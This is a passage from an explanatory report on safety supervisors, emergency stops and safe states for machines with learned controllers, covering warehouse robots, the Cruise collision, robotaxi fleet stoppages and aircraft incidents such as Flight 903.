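A supervisor that returns control as soon as the danger passes may have to take it back immediately. Suppose the warehouse robot stops whenever a person is closer than 3.2 metres, and someone is standing at almost exactly that distance. Small errors in the scanner's readings would make the robot start and brake several times a second. This wears out the brakes and can make a machine unstable if the two controllers interfere with each other.

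The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The robot might stop when a person comes within 3.2 metres but start again only when the person has been more than 3.7 metres away for two seconds. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Other supervisors, such as trips in process plants, wait for a person to reset them.

A stricter condition for returning control prevents rapid switching but does not correct the main controller. If the robot's network keeps directing it through a glass door, the supervisor can repeatedly stop the robot and return control to the network.

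### Altering a command instead of replacing it

A fallback that brakes as hard as possible may be needlessly strong when a command is only slightly too fast. Some supervisors instead change the command only as much as necessary. AEGIS, the robot-arm filter described earlier, works this way.

These filters usually rely on a control barrier function, h(x). It is positive when the machine's state x is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge. For a machine whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under a command u, the filter requires

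∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first part is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at the edge and grows with h, so the machine may approach the edge quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. At the edge itself, h may no longer fall. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_main‖², subject to the condition above and the machine's limits on u

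Here u_main is the main controller's command. If it already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged.

For a robot driving towards a fixed obstacle, h can be the distance minus the minimum allowed. If the command is a speed and α simply multiplies h by a constant, the condition becomes

speed ≤ α × (distance − minimum distance)

If α is 1 per second, the distance is 1.5 metres and the minimum distance is 0.5 metres, the highest permitted speed is 1 metre per second. The supervisor reduces a command of 2 metres per second to 1 and leaves a command of 0.8 unchanged.

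The value of α has to suit the robot's brakes. At 1 per second, the filter starts to slow a robot moving at 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres from the obstacle. The robot must then brake at 2 metres per second squared, which is the most the warehouse robot can manage. At 2 per second, the filter would not start to slow the robot until it was 1.5 metres away, and the robot would need to brake twice as hard. It could not do so, and would therefore violate the condition, even though the condition looks correct mathematically.

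A moving person can also make the condition impossible to satisfy. If someone 1.5 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the condition limits the robot's speed to 1 − 1.6, or −0.6 metres per second, so the robot would have to reverse. If it cannot, the guarantee no longer holds. The protective distance avoids this problem by requiring only that the robot stop before the person reaches it.

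The speed formula also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If the command is an acceleration, it does not affect the distance immediately, so the condition contains no command for the filter to adjust. Engineers can fix this by including the speed v in h, for example as h = 2a(d − d_min) − v², where a is the braking deceleration, d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min is the minimum allowed distance. Then h is positive only while the robot can still stop before the distance falls to d_min.

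A shield is a filter for controllers that choose between a few distinct actions, such as driving forward, turning or waiting at a junction. Designers can compute one in advance. They rule out every action that could cause a collision, then every action that could lead to a situation with no allowed actions left, and repeat the second step until nothing changes. If a robot can neither pass a forklift in a narrow aisle nor reverse out of the aisle, the shield blocks the turn into it whenever a forklift could come the other way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests using shields for individual bad actions and switching to a fallback for more serious problems. But the number of situations grows quickly as vehicles are added, and three vehicles with 100 possible positions each can be arranged in a million ways.

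### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two working Simplex systems, which they described first in a September 2025 preprint and then in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026). In both, the neural network and the supervisor run on the same chip. A small program called a hypervisor divides the chip's processor cores, memory and connections between two isolated domains. One domain runs the neural network, and the other runs the supervisor and the fallback. Only the second domain can command the motors. Three of the researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

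Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm. A motor turns the arm to keep the rod upright. The main controller was a small neural network with 769 adjustable numbers, trained in simulation. The fallback was a standard linear controller, which sets the motor voltage in proportion to the errors in the two angles and their speeds.

The supervisor combines these four errors into an instability index, xᵀPx, where x is the list of errors and P is a fixed table of numbers. The index works like the Lyapunov function above. It is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only once the index falls below 0.1. The supervisor also switches to the fallback if the network's commands stop arriving on time.

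When someone pushed the rod, the network drove it towards instability, and the supervisor switched to the fallback, which brought it back. Calculating the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds. Sending the state to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements. The controller needs a command every 4 milliseconds, so the slowest response left only 0.02 milliseconds to spare.

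Nesti and colleagues tested the estimated region by simulating states along its edge with the pendulum's parameters changed by 5 per cent, and the fallback recovered from all of them. They acknowledge that this is not a proof. They also did not check where the next command would take the pendulum, although they say a full guarantee requires it. They left this check out because timing was tight, their estimate of the region was cautious, and its absence had caused no failures in their experiments.

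The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. Its lidar measured the distance to obstacles straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. The supervisor limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second in an outer zone and 1 metre per second in a middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor.

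They report four kinds of test:

- In a normal run, the rover reached the end without a safety stop. The network never asked for more than 1 metre per second, so the speed limits had no effect.
- When the rover drove at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, the zones stopped it before it hit.
- When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the supervisor ordered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle.
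- To imitate a cyberattack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved from side to side and the supervisor repeatedly slowed it, but it reached the end without a collision or a safety stop.

These tests show that the design works, but not how often it would fail. The paper mostly describes single examples and gives no number of runs for the rover. It also mentions a weakness in the side zones. The researchers made these smaller because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide, and full-sized zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. The supervisor's protection at the sides therefore depended partly on a speed limit in the controller it was meant to guard against, and the simulated attack removed that limit.

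The two domains are also not fully isolated. On the rover, both use the same lidar distances and run versions of Ubuntu 22.04. In both machines, a failure of the chip or the hypervisor could disable the network and supervisor together. The hypervisor does protect against a common kind of fault, in which the network's software freezes, overloads its processor or lets in an attacker. A second chip would protect against more faults but would add weight, cost and power consumption.

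### What the guarantees assume

Each of these methods can come with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee depends on conditions that are assumed rather than proven. The table shows how the warehouse robot's protective distance of 3.14 metres changes when one of these conditions does not hold.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor knows the true state | The scanner reads 0.3 metres too far | 3.44 m |
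| Disturbances stay within the assumed range | The person runs at 4 metres per second | 5.90 m |
| The model of the machine is accurate | An oily floor cuts braking to 0.8 metres per second squared | 7.04 m |
| The machine has enough braking power | A failed brake halves the deceleration | 5.74 m |
| The program runs on time | The stop signal is half a second late | 4.94 m |

Designers can allow for some of these errors in advance, but allowing for all of them at once would make the robot stop for people who are far away. Supervisors therefore often also check whether the assumptions behind their design still hold. A timer can stop the machine if the program is late, and a plausibility check can reject a reading that jumps by several metres instantly.

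Intervening on a wrong state estimate can be worse than failing to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation system could cause Auto GCAS to roll a safe aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does not intervene when it detects a fault in equipment it depends on. This is sensible with a pilot on board, but a machine with nobody in control would need another way to reach safety.

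A more precise calculation cannot compensate for an error in the system's model of the world. Zheng and colleagues point out that if a pedestrian is missing from that model, every later step can follow logically from it and still be wrong about the actual street.

### Who writes the rules

People choose the numbers in these rules in different ways. A standards committee chose the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, test pilots' reactions determined the timing of Auto GCAS, and Nesti and colleagues adjusted their zones until the rover stopped in time. Converting written requirements into precise conditions is slow, and researchers have begun to use language models for it.

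Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, describe one such system for robots that work beside people. They instruct a language model to act as a senior safety expert and interpret ISO 13849-1, a standard on the safety-related parts of control systems. The model identifies the quantities that matter, and the procedure combines them into a condition for safe operation:

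distance ≥ v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × d_brake

Here v_max is the highest speed at which the person and robot can approach each other, T_stop is the delay before a stop signal goes out, and d_brake is the robot's braking distance. The language model is used only at the design stage. Once the robot is running, ordinary code applies the condition, but it relies on a learned detector to find the person. In tests of 10,000 cycles across three scenes, the delay averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene, and never exceeded 58.

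The condition includes the person's movement during the delay but not while the robot brakes. For the warehouse robot, with a closing speed of 3.6 metres per second and a delay of 0.15 seconds, it gives a distance of 2.04 metres instead of 3.14. If the supervisor acted at that distance, the robot would still be moving at about 1 metre per second when it reached the person.

The extra half of the braking distance does not solve this, because it covers the person's walk only if the robot is travelling faster than 6.4 metres per second, however good its brakes are. Huang and colleagues designed their system for a robot arm, which can stop much faster than a shelf carrier, so the error would be smaller for the arm. Their system also slows the robot when the person enters a warning zone, before they reach the stopping distance.

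It is unclear whether the language model or the researchers left out the term, since a fixed step in their procedure sets the form of the condition. The choice of source may have contributed, because the calculation that includes walking speed is in ISO 13855. Huang and colleagues say engineers must verify the generated conditions, and they do not claim the system is certified.

Zheng and colleagues warn more generally that a generated formula can be well formed and still misstate the requirement, leave out an exception or add a physically wrong assumption. They recommend that a language model only propose rules, and that independent tools and people check them. Software can confirm that a rule is consistent and that the code implements it correctly. But to find a missing term, the checker needs a correct statement of the requirement from another source.

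A rule written by a language model is still much easier to check than a learned model that judges each scene as it happens. The rule is short and does not change, so an engineer can find the missing 1.1 metres with a hand calculation. If the mistake is unrelated to the controller's errors, it only makes the supervisor less reliable, as a human engineer's mistake would.

A misunderstanding becomes a shared source of error when it affects several parts of the design. A robot's controller and the model that wrote its safety rules might come from the same model family, or a developer might ask one model to write both a rule and its tests. If that model leaves a person's movement during braking out of the rule, it will leave it out of the tests too, and the faulty rule will pass. Using a different model for the tests may not be enough, because coding agents built on different models made the same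 geometry mistake in the experiment described earlier. A safer check is to measure how far the real robot travels before it stops, and to work out separately how far a person could walk in that time.

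## Emergency stops and safe states

After the supervisor triggers a stop, its signal still has to reach the motors and brakes. On most machines, the stop ends with the power off. Some machines become dangerous when they lose power, so they need a more complicated way to reach a safe state.

### From the button to the motor

The red emergency stop button on the side of the warehouse robot contains two pairs of contacts, and a small current flows through each pair whenever the robot is allowed to drive. Pressing the button forces both pairs apart, and a latch keeps them open. Two separate wires connect the contacts to a safety relay, a small box of dedicated electronics that lets the motors run only while both currents flow. The supervisor's stop output also goes to this relay on two wires.

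Each set of contacts and its wire form a channel. Nidec's *Machine safety functions in variable speed drives* (2017), an article by a motor drive manufacturer, describes two channels as the most common arrangement for machinery. Either channel can stop the machine, and the machine also stops if their signals don't match. If one pair of contacts welds shut, the button still opens the other pair, and the mismatch reveals the fault. A cut wire has the same effect as a pressed button. A crushed cable is worse, because it can press the two wires together and keep current flowing in both. Many relays therefore send different test pulses down each wire, and a pulse arriving on the wrong wire reveals the short circuit.

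The relay's output goes to the drive, the electronics that power the motor. In SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept*, the relay disconnects a 24-volt signal at both poles, which stops the drive from producing torque. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains what happens inside the drive.

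A typical drive turns direct current into three alternating currents, which create a rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. Six transistors do the switching, three on the positive side and three on the negative. A microprocessor sends them precisely timed pulses, which cross an insulating gap as light inside components called optocouplers. In a function called safe torque off, a separate circuit stops the motor by cutting the voltage that supplies the optocouplers. The microprocessor may keep sending pulses, but they no longer reach the transistors.

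Some drives have one cut-off for the upper three transistors and another for the lower three. Current can flow through the motor only if at least one transistor in each group is on, so either cut-off alone can stop the current. According to Werner and colleagues, a working pulse pattern is too complex for interference or faulty parts to produce by chance. The motor can still jerk by up to half a turn if certain pairs of faults occur at the same moment. With a 20:1 gearbox and wheels 60 centimetres in circumference, that would move the warehouse robot up to 1.5 centimetres.

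A moving robot keeps rolling after its motors lose torque. On a smooth floor, a robot that decelerates at 0.15 m/s² would coast for 13 metres from full speed. The relay therefore also cuts the current that holds the warehouse robot's spring brakes open, so the brakes close and stop the robot within a metre.

A broken cut-off shows no sign of failure until someone needs to use it. Drives can test many parts continuously, but some tests would interrupt the machine's work. For duplicated parts that need such tests, Werner and colleagues give maximum test intervals of a year, three months or a day, depending on the required safety level. The machine must not run if a test is overdue. On average, a fault remains hidden for six months with yearly tests and 12 hours with daily tests.

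### Keeping the learned model out of the circuit

An emergency stop would be cheaper but less reliable if the button sent its signal to the computer that runs the neural network and that computer commanded a speed of zero. A frozen computer would never read the signal, and a working one might not read it until the model had finished its current run. An attacker who can change the speed commands might also be able to block the stop.

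Werner and colleagues count a stop signal that passes through the drive's own microprocessor as a single channel. Because one channel is not enough for most machines, they call for a second, independent way to remove the torque. A computer that runs a large neural network has far more software that could go wrong than a motor drive.

The computer running the network can receive a copy of the emergency stop signal. Without it, the network might keep commanding full speed during the stop, and the robot could lurch forward when power returns. But the stop should not wait for the computer to respond. The stop button should also bypass the supervisor's program, because people are most likely to press it when the supervisor has missed a problem.

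### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, whereas a sensor or supervisor triggers a protective stop automatically. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes dedicated protective-stop inputs, which can take signals from devices that detect people.

Emergency stops and protective stops may use the same cut-off in the drive, but different rules apply to them. Werner and colleagues explain that an emergency stop must work in every operating mode and override all other functions. It stays active until someone resets it where it was triggered, at a spot from which they can check that the danger zone is clear. Resetting it must not restart the machine, because restarting requires a separate command. In some designs, a protective stop can end by itself, for example when a worker has left the robot's path.

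An emergency stop is an additional measure and must not replace guards or automatic stops, partly because people react slowly. If a worker needs two seconds to recognise the danger and reach the button, the warehouse robot travels 4 metres before it starts to brake, which is more than the protective distance of 3.14 metres calculated earlier. The button is more useful for problems that the supervisor cannot detect, such as smoke from the battery, a sleeve caught in a wheel or a robot about to hand bleach to a child.

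### Three categories of stop

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Someone opens a guard, and the motor behind it coasts to a halt |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, and then their power goes off | A sugar centrifuge becomes unbalanced and has to stop before its drum, which weighs tonnes, breaks loose |
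| 2 | The motors slow the machine and then stay powered | A machine tool holds its exact position while someone measures the workpiece |

These examples come from Werner and colleagues. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop can take a robot arm off its planned path because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stands still, which matters if something fragile is beside it. Emergency stops must be category 0 or 1 so that the power is off at the end. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so a fault could restart the motor. The drive therefore monitors the motor's position and cuts the torque if the motor moves too far.

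A category 1 stop relies on the drive to brake the motor, but the drive may be the part that has failed. In an arrangement from Schneider Electric's *Application Examples STO*, the safety relay signals the drive to stop immediately and removes the torque after a fixed delay. Werner and colleagues warn that nothing monitors the drive during this delay. In the worst case, the motor could speed up.

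Suppose the warehouse robot has a one-second delay before it loses power, and a faulty drive accelerates it at 1 metre per second squared during that time. It travels 2.5 metres and reaches 3 metres per second, and its spring brakes then need another 2.25 metres to stop it. The total is 4.75 metres, compared with 1 metre for a normal stop. If a monitor detects within 0.1 seconds that the robot is not slowing down and cuts the torque immediately, it stops in 1.3 metres. Werner and colleagues consider such monitoring essential for the centrifuge.

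Monitoring cannot restore a drive's ability to brake. Every inverter-based drive that Werner and colleagues knew of had a single-channel power stage, so one fault could weaken or disable the motor's braking. This is unacceptable on machines where people work close to heavy rollers that could pull them in. These machines may need a separate mechanical brake.

### Treating silence as a stop signal

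A watchdog is a timer that stops the machine unless a program keeps resetting it. On the warehouse robot, the supervisor's program could reset the timer every 10 milliseconds. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and opens the safety relay. The program should reset the timer at the end of the safety check, after reading the scanner and comparing the distance with its limits. A separate background routine may keep resetting the timer even when the safety check hangs.

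A wireless stop button should stop the machine when its signal is lost. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld pendant from FORT Robotics that lets a person stop Agility's humanoid robot Digit 5. A pendant that transmitted only when someone pressed its button would not work with a flat battery or out of range, and nobody would find out until they needed it. A safer pendant transmits permission to run many times a second, and the robot stops when the messages cease. Each message should include a number that increases each time, so that a stuck transmitter repeating an old message does not keep the robot running.

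The designer has to decide how long the robot can go without a message before it stops. Suppose a pendant sends 20 messages a second and the radio link loses one in a hundred at random. If the robot stops after two missing messages in a row, it will stop needlessly about 170 times a day. If it waits for four, this happens only about once every two months, but the robot travels an extra 20 centimetres at full speed before it reacts. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for instance when the robot drives behind a steel rack, so needless stops would be more frequent.

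Stopping a machine when communication fails is safe only if stopping leaves it in a safe state. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the company's two-legged robot Digit, whose safety controller was outside the robot. When communication with the robot failed, the robot fell over.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

A hoist, for example, is not safe without power, because its load can drop. Spring brakes solve most of this problem by holding the load without electricity, but no such device is enough for other machines.

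| Machine | If all power goes off | Safe state | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | It falls | Sitting or kneeling in a stable position | Leg motors, balance sensors, their controller and the battery, for a few seconds |
| Car in a fast lane | It rolls to a halt in traffic | Parked clear of traffic with its hazard lights on | Steering, brakes, power and enough perception to find a clear path, perhaps for a minute |
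| Aircraft | It may lose control as well as thrust | On the ground | Flight controls, navigation and power for the flight computers, until it has landed |
| Nuclear reactor | The chain reaction stops, but the fuel stays hot | Shut down and cooled | A supply of water, a way to carry heat away and working instruments, for days or longer |

The controller uses many of the parts in the last column in normal operation, so a single fault can both cause the emergency and prevent the machine from reaching its safe state.

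A car needs little more than brakes to stop in its lane. But a driver approaching from behind at 108 kilometres per hour needs about 110 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking. Pulling over is safer for traffic, but it requires steering and reliable information about what is beside and in front of the car, both of which a damaged car may lack.

An aircraft cannot make itself safe by stopping, as a car sometimes can by stopping in its lane. A small drone can sometimes land where it is or open a parachute, but a larger aircraft has to reach a suitable landing site. An aircraft that glides 15 metres for each metre of height it loses can cover about 45 kilometres after an engine failure at 3,000 metres, if its controls still work. Auto GCAS, the system described earlier that saved the F-16, only has to pull the aircraft away from the ground, because it can then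 return control to a pilot. An aircraft without a pilot also needs a fallback that can land it.

A reactor needs protection the longest after an emergency stop. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay still produces about 6 per cent of full power at first and roughly 0.4 per cent a day later. In a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, about 13 megawatts remain after a day, enough to boil away nearly 6 litres of water a second. At Fukushima in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then flooded backup generators and electrical equipment, which disabled several supposedly separate means of cooling at once, and three reactor cores melted.

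### Walking robots

Digit 5 stands nearly six feet tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (26 kilometres per hour). It could strike anyone within about 1.8 metres, or further if its arms were outstretched. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and fall more slowly, but it would still be dangerous to someone standing beside it.

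The third generation of Agility's Digit robot initially had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added the external safety controller that could cause falls, and later put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot. This computer can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before the power goes off or when communication fails. The Robot Report covered these additions in 2025. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that after someone presses the emergency stop, the power stays on until the robot has stopped without falling.

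Agility did not consider this sufficient to protect people nearby, so it kept operating these robots behind physical barriers. Digit 5, which the company unveiled on 15 September 2026, is meant to work without them. When a person comes near, it can move away, stand still or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Lowering the robot before anything goes wrong is sensible because, if its power then fails, a kneeling robot is less likely to topple and has less far to fall.

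This response relies on complicated technology both to detect people and to keep the robot balanced. Digit 5 detects people with learned models that run on an Nvidia computer inside the robot. Koetsier also mentions an independent safety controller, but if the learned models miss a worker, that controller can react only if it has another source of information. The partnership with FORT Robotics could provide one, since it includes systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. The robot can lower itself only while its legs, balance sensors and battery work, so a sudden failure in one of them could still make it fall before it has knelt.

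*Built for the Real World* gives no figures for how often the robot fails to detect a person, how long it takes to reach a stable position or how often it falls. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility says its robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours in total. Even if none had fallen dangerously in that time, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that such falls happen less than once every 22,000 hours or so. It would also be weak evidence about Digit 5, because the earlier models worked behind barriers and had different hardware.

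The lack of public data makes it hard to compare walking robots with wheeled ones. Claims Journal describes legged robots as less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people. A wide, heavy wheeled base removes the problem of falling when power is lost, but a robot with one cannot climb stairs. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety. Recent work covered ways to handle falls and hardware failures, but safety standards lagged behind the technology.

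### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

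The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for Cruise and published its findings in January 2024, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, it was programmed to leave the traffic lane if the car could still drive. One of the car's cameras still had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of her. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

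Pulling over after a minor collision is a reasonable default because a stationary car can cause another crash. But moving is safe only if nobody is in front of the car or underneath it, and Cruise's software based its decision to move on a mistaken assessment of the collision. A simple comparison of wheel speeds, which did not depend on recognising a person, ended the manoeuvre.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to collisions. A simple supervisor could require a car to stay still after any significant impact until a person has checked around and beneath it. An acceleration sensor can detect most hard impacts without any learned perception. Under this rule, stopped cars would block some lanes unnecessarily, and staying still would be the wrong response on a railway crossing or beside a fire. Even so, the supervisor should require better evidence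 to let a car move after a collision than to keep it still.

### When a whole fleet stops

A single stationary robotaxi is usually only a nuisance. Suppose a city has 1,000 of them, and each gets stuck in the road for 10 minutes once every 100 hours. If they get stuck independently, fewer than two are stuck at any moment on average, and the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about 1 in 100,000. These estimates don't apply if a shared cause can stop many of them at the same time.

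On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they should proceed. Waymo wrote afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The company suspended its service during the outage.

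The whole fleet relied on the same remote workers. If they can answer 60 requests a minute and 80 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 10 minutes. Each car behaves cautiously, but together they can block the streets that ambulances and repair crews need.

More than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) cites the city's traffic police, who began receiving reports at 8:57 pm. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The account gives no cause, so it is unclear whether a safety function stopped the cars or they simply failed. In either case, a stationary car was not a safe state for its passengers. The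 doors, lights and emergency call need to keep working when the driving system stops working.

Several later incidents in San Francisco had causes outside the cars:

- After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in heavy traffic. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, some ran out of power and had to be towed, but nobody reported any injuries. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire.
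- In November 2026, cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams, and Waymo temporarily paused its service, as Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports.

Stopping before a flooded street may well have been right, since deep water can disable a car or sweep it away. The July incident shows a different weakness, which is that an electric car waiting in traffic with its computers, sensors and air conditioning running uses up the energy it needs to leave. A supervisor could reserve part of the battery for leaving and send the car to a parking place before its charge falls too low.

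These incidents show that an operator should consider more than a stop's effect on one vehicle, though they do not show that the cars should have kept driving. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's service operates in 15 US cities and is still expanding, while its cars still meet situations for which they have no set response. As fleets grow, one unforeseen situation can stop more cars at once. Operators can reduce the effect by keeping cars away from an affected area, letting them clear a junction before they wait, and making sure that police and firefighters can move them by hand.

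### Slow, hold, retreat or stop

A supervisor with several responses can often avoid the disadvantages of an immediate stop.

Slowing down is usually the least disruptive option. The warehouse robot's speed cap at 4 metres lets it keep working while needing much less room to brake. But the supervisor must check that the robot slows down, and cut its power if it does not.

Holding means standing still with the motors powered, as in a category 2 stop. It suits a robot waiting for someone to pass or an arm carrying a heavy object. It uses energy and depends on the motors, so it should have a time limit.

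Retreating moves the machine to a better place. A robot can back out of a fire exit, and a car can clear a railway crossing. A robot arm may also need to retreat after it has pressed someone's hand against a table, because stopping with the brakes on would keep the hand trapped. Retreat is the most demanding response because the machine has to establish that its path is clear, which the Cruise car had not done when it tried to retreat.

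On a machine that is stable without power, a full stop with the power off needs the least equipment. The warehouse robot needs only the relay and spring brakes. The supervisor can therefore try a gentler response first and use the full stop if that fails or takes too long. A walking robot's supervisor should bring it to a supported or kneeling position before cutting the power, unless the legs have become dangerous.

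The right response also depends on what the machine was doing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action halfway can create new risks. A robot that is placing a heavy box on a high shelf might drop it if it lets go, or leave it balanced on the edge if it backs away. Engineers should therefore define approved ways to end each action in advance. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing them by choosing random moments to withdraw the robot's permission to act, then comparing what it does with the approved plan. If the task has eight stages and the supervisor has four responses, there are 32 combinations to examine. Engineers should repeat the important ones with the main computer switched off.

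## False interventions, bypassed supervisors and retrained controllers

Even a well-designed stop has drawbacks, and a supervisor that causes too many needless stops can make a machine less safe. The number of needless stops and missed dangerous errors depends on the controller as well as the supervisor.

### Putting a cost on both kinds of error

The bound on missed failures calculated earlier leaves out false interventions. Littlewood and Rushby combine both in a limit on the risk per hour:

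risk ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2)

The first bracket is the earlier bound, and c1 is the worst cost of a missed intervention. In the second bracket, M2 is the rate of false interventions from shared elements. PB2 is the probability that the supervisor has a fault that could make it intervene needlessly, and FB2 is how often it would intervene needlessly if it had such a fault. The worst cost of a false intervention is c2.

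The controller's failure rate, FA, appears only in the first bracket, so a more reliable controller does not reduce false interventions. If false interventions have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby would require a PB2 as low as 1 in a million. They would accept about 1 in 1,000 if testing showed that even a faulty supervisor would rarely intervene needlessly.

Nobody could make either claim about the warehouse robot, whose scanner stops it for drifting plastic wrap. Its PB2 is 1, but each needless stop delays it by only a few seconds, and the operator can count the stops.

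Fewer needless stops usually mean more missed interventions, because both errors depend on the same measurement. Suppose the scanner sweeps the aisle 25 times a second, and dust causes a false reading in one sweep in a thousand. If one reading is enough to stop the robot, it stops needlessly 90 times an hour. Requiring two readings in a row reduces this to about twice a day, and requiring three reduces it to about once in 11,000 hours. But each extra sweep takes 0.04 seconds, in which the robot and a person walking towards it get 14 centimetres closer. Unless the protective distance grows to match, the robot will stop too late for some people.

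Better information can reduce both errors. A supervisor that always allows for an oily floor needs 7.04 metres to protect someone walking towards the robot, but on a floor known to be dry, 3.14 metres is enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to mobile robots. Its supervisor calculates the region from which its fallback can recover under current conditions, and can choose among several fallbacks. This gives the main controller more freedom, but if the supervisor treated an oily floor as dry, it would act too late.

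### American Airlines Flight 903

On Flight 903, the Airbus A300 mentioned earlier, a monitor worked as designed and blanked the main flight displays because the aircraft was rolling so fast. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the aviation regulator, explains that the computers that drew the displays also checked the incoming data. If the roll angle, pitch angle or airspeed changed faster than a set limit, the computers restarted and tested themselves for several seconds to avoid showing the pilots false readings.

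On 12 May 1997, the aircraft stalled at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida, and rolled steeply to both sides. The captain said the displays disappeared for two to three seconds, which left only the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

NTSB Reports (1997), an independent archive of NTSB records, gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to use the proper recovery technique. The crew regained control at about 13,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously hurt. The blank displays did not cause the stall, but the NTSB recommended changing the software so that it would not reset during an upset.

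Littlewood and Rushby blame the decision to use roll rate as a sign of corrupt data. One alternative they suggest is a checksum, a number calculated from the data and sent with it. If the data changes on the way, the checksum almost always fails to match, while a correct but extreme reading passes.

The risk expression does not account for this kind of failure, because a monitor that follows its rule counts as perfect, with a PB2 of zero. Engineers therefore have to assess separately how well the monitored condition indicates the event that matters.

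Another protection on the same aircraft intervened too little. A limiter reduced how far the rudder could move as airspeed rose, from 14.5 degrees at 220 knots to 7 degrees at 270 knots. According to NTSB (2022), it could keep up only with moderate changes in airspeed. During the upset, the aircraft gained speed quickly and the rudder exceeded its limit, apparently under strong pedal pressure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

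On the 737 MAX, false interventions were far more dangerous than missed ones. The aircraft's larger engines changed its handling when the nose was high, so Boeing added MCAS, an automatic function that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

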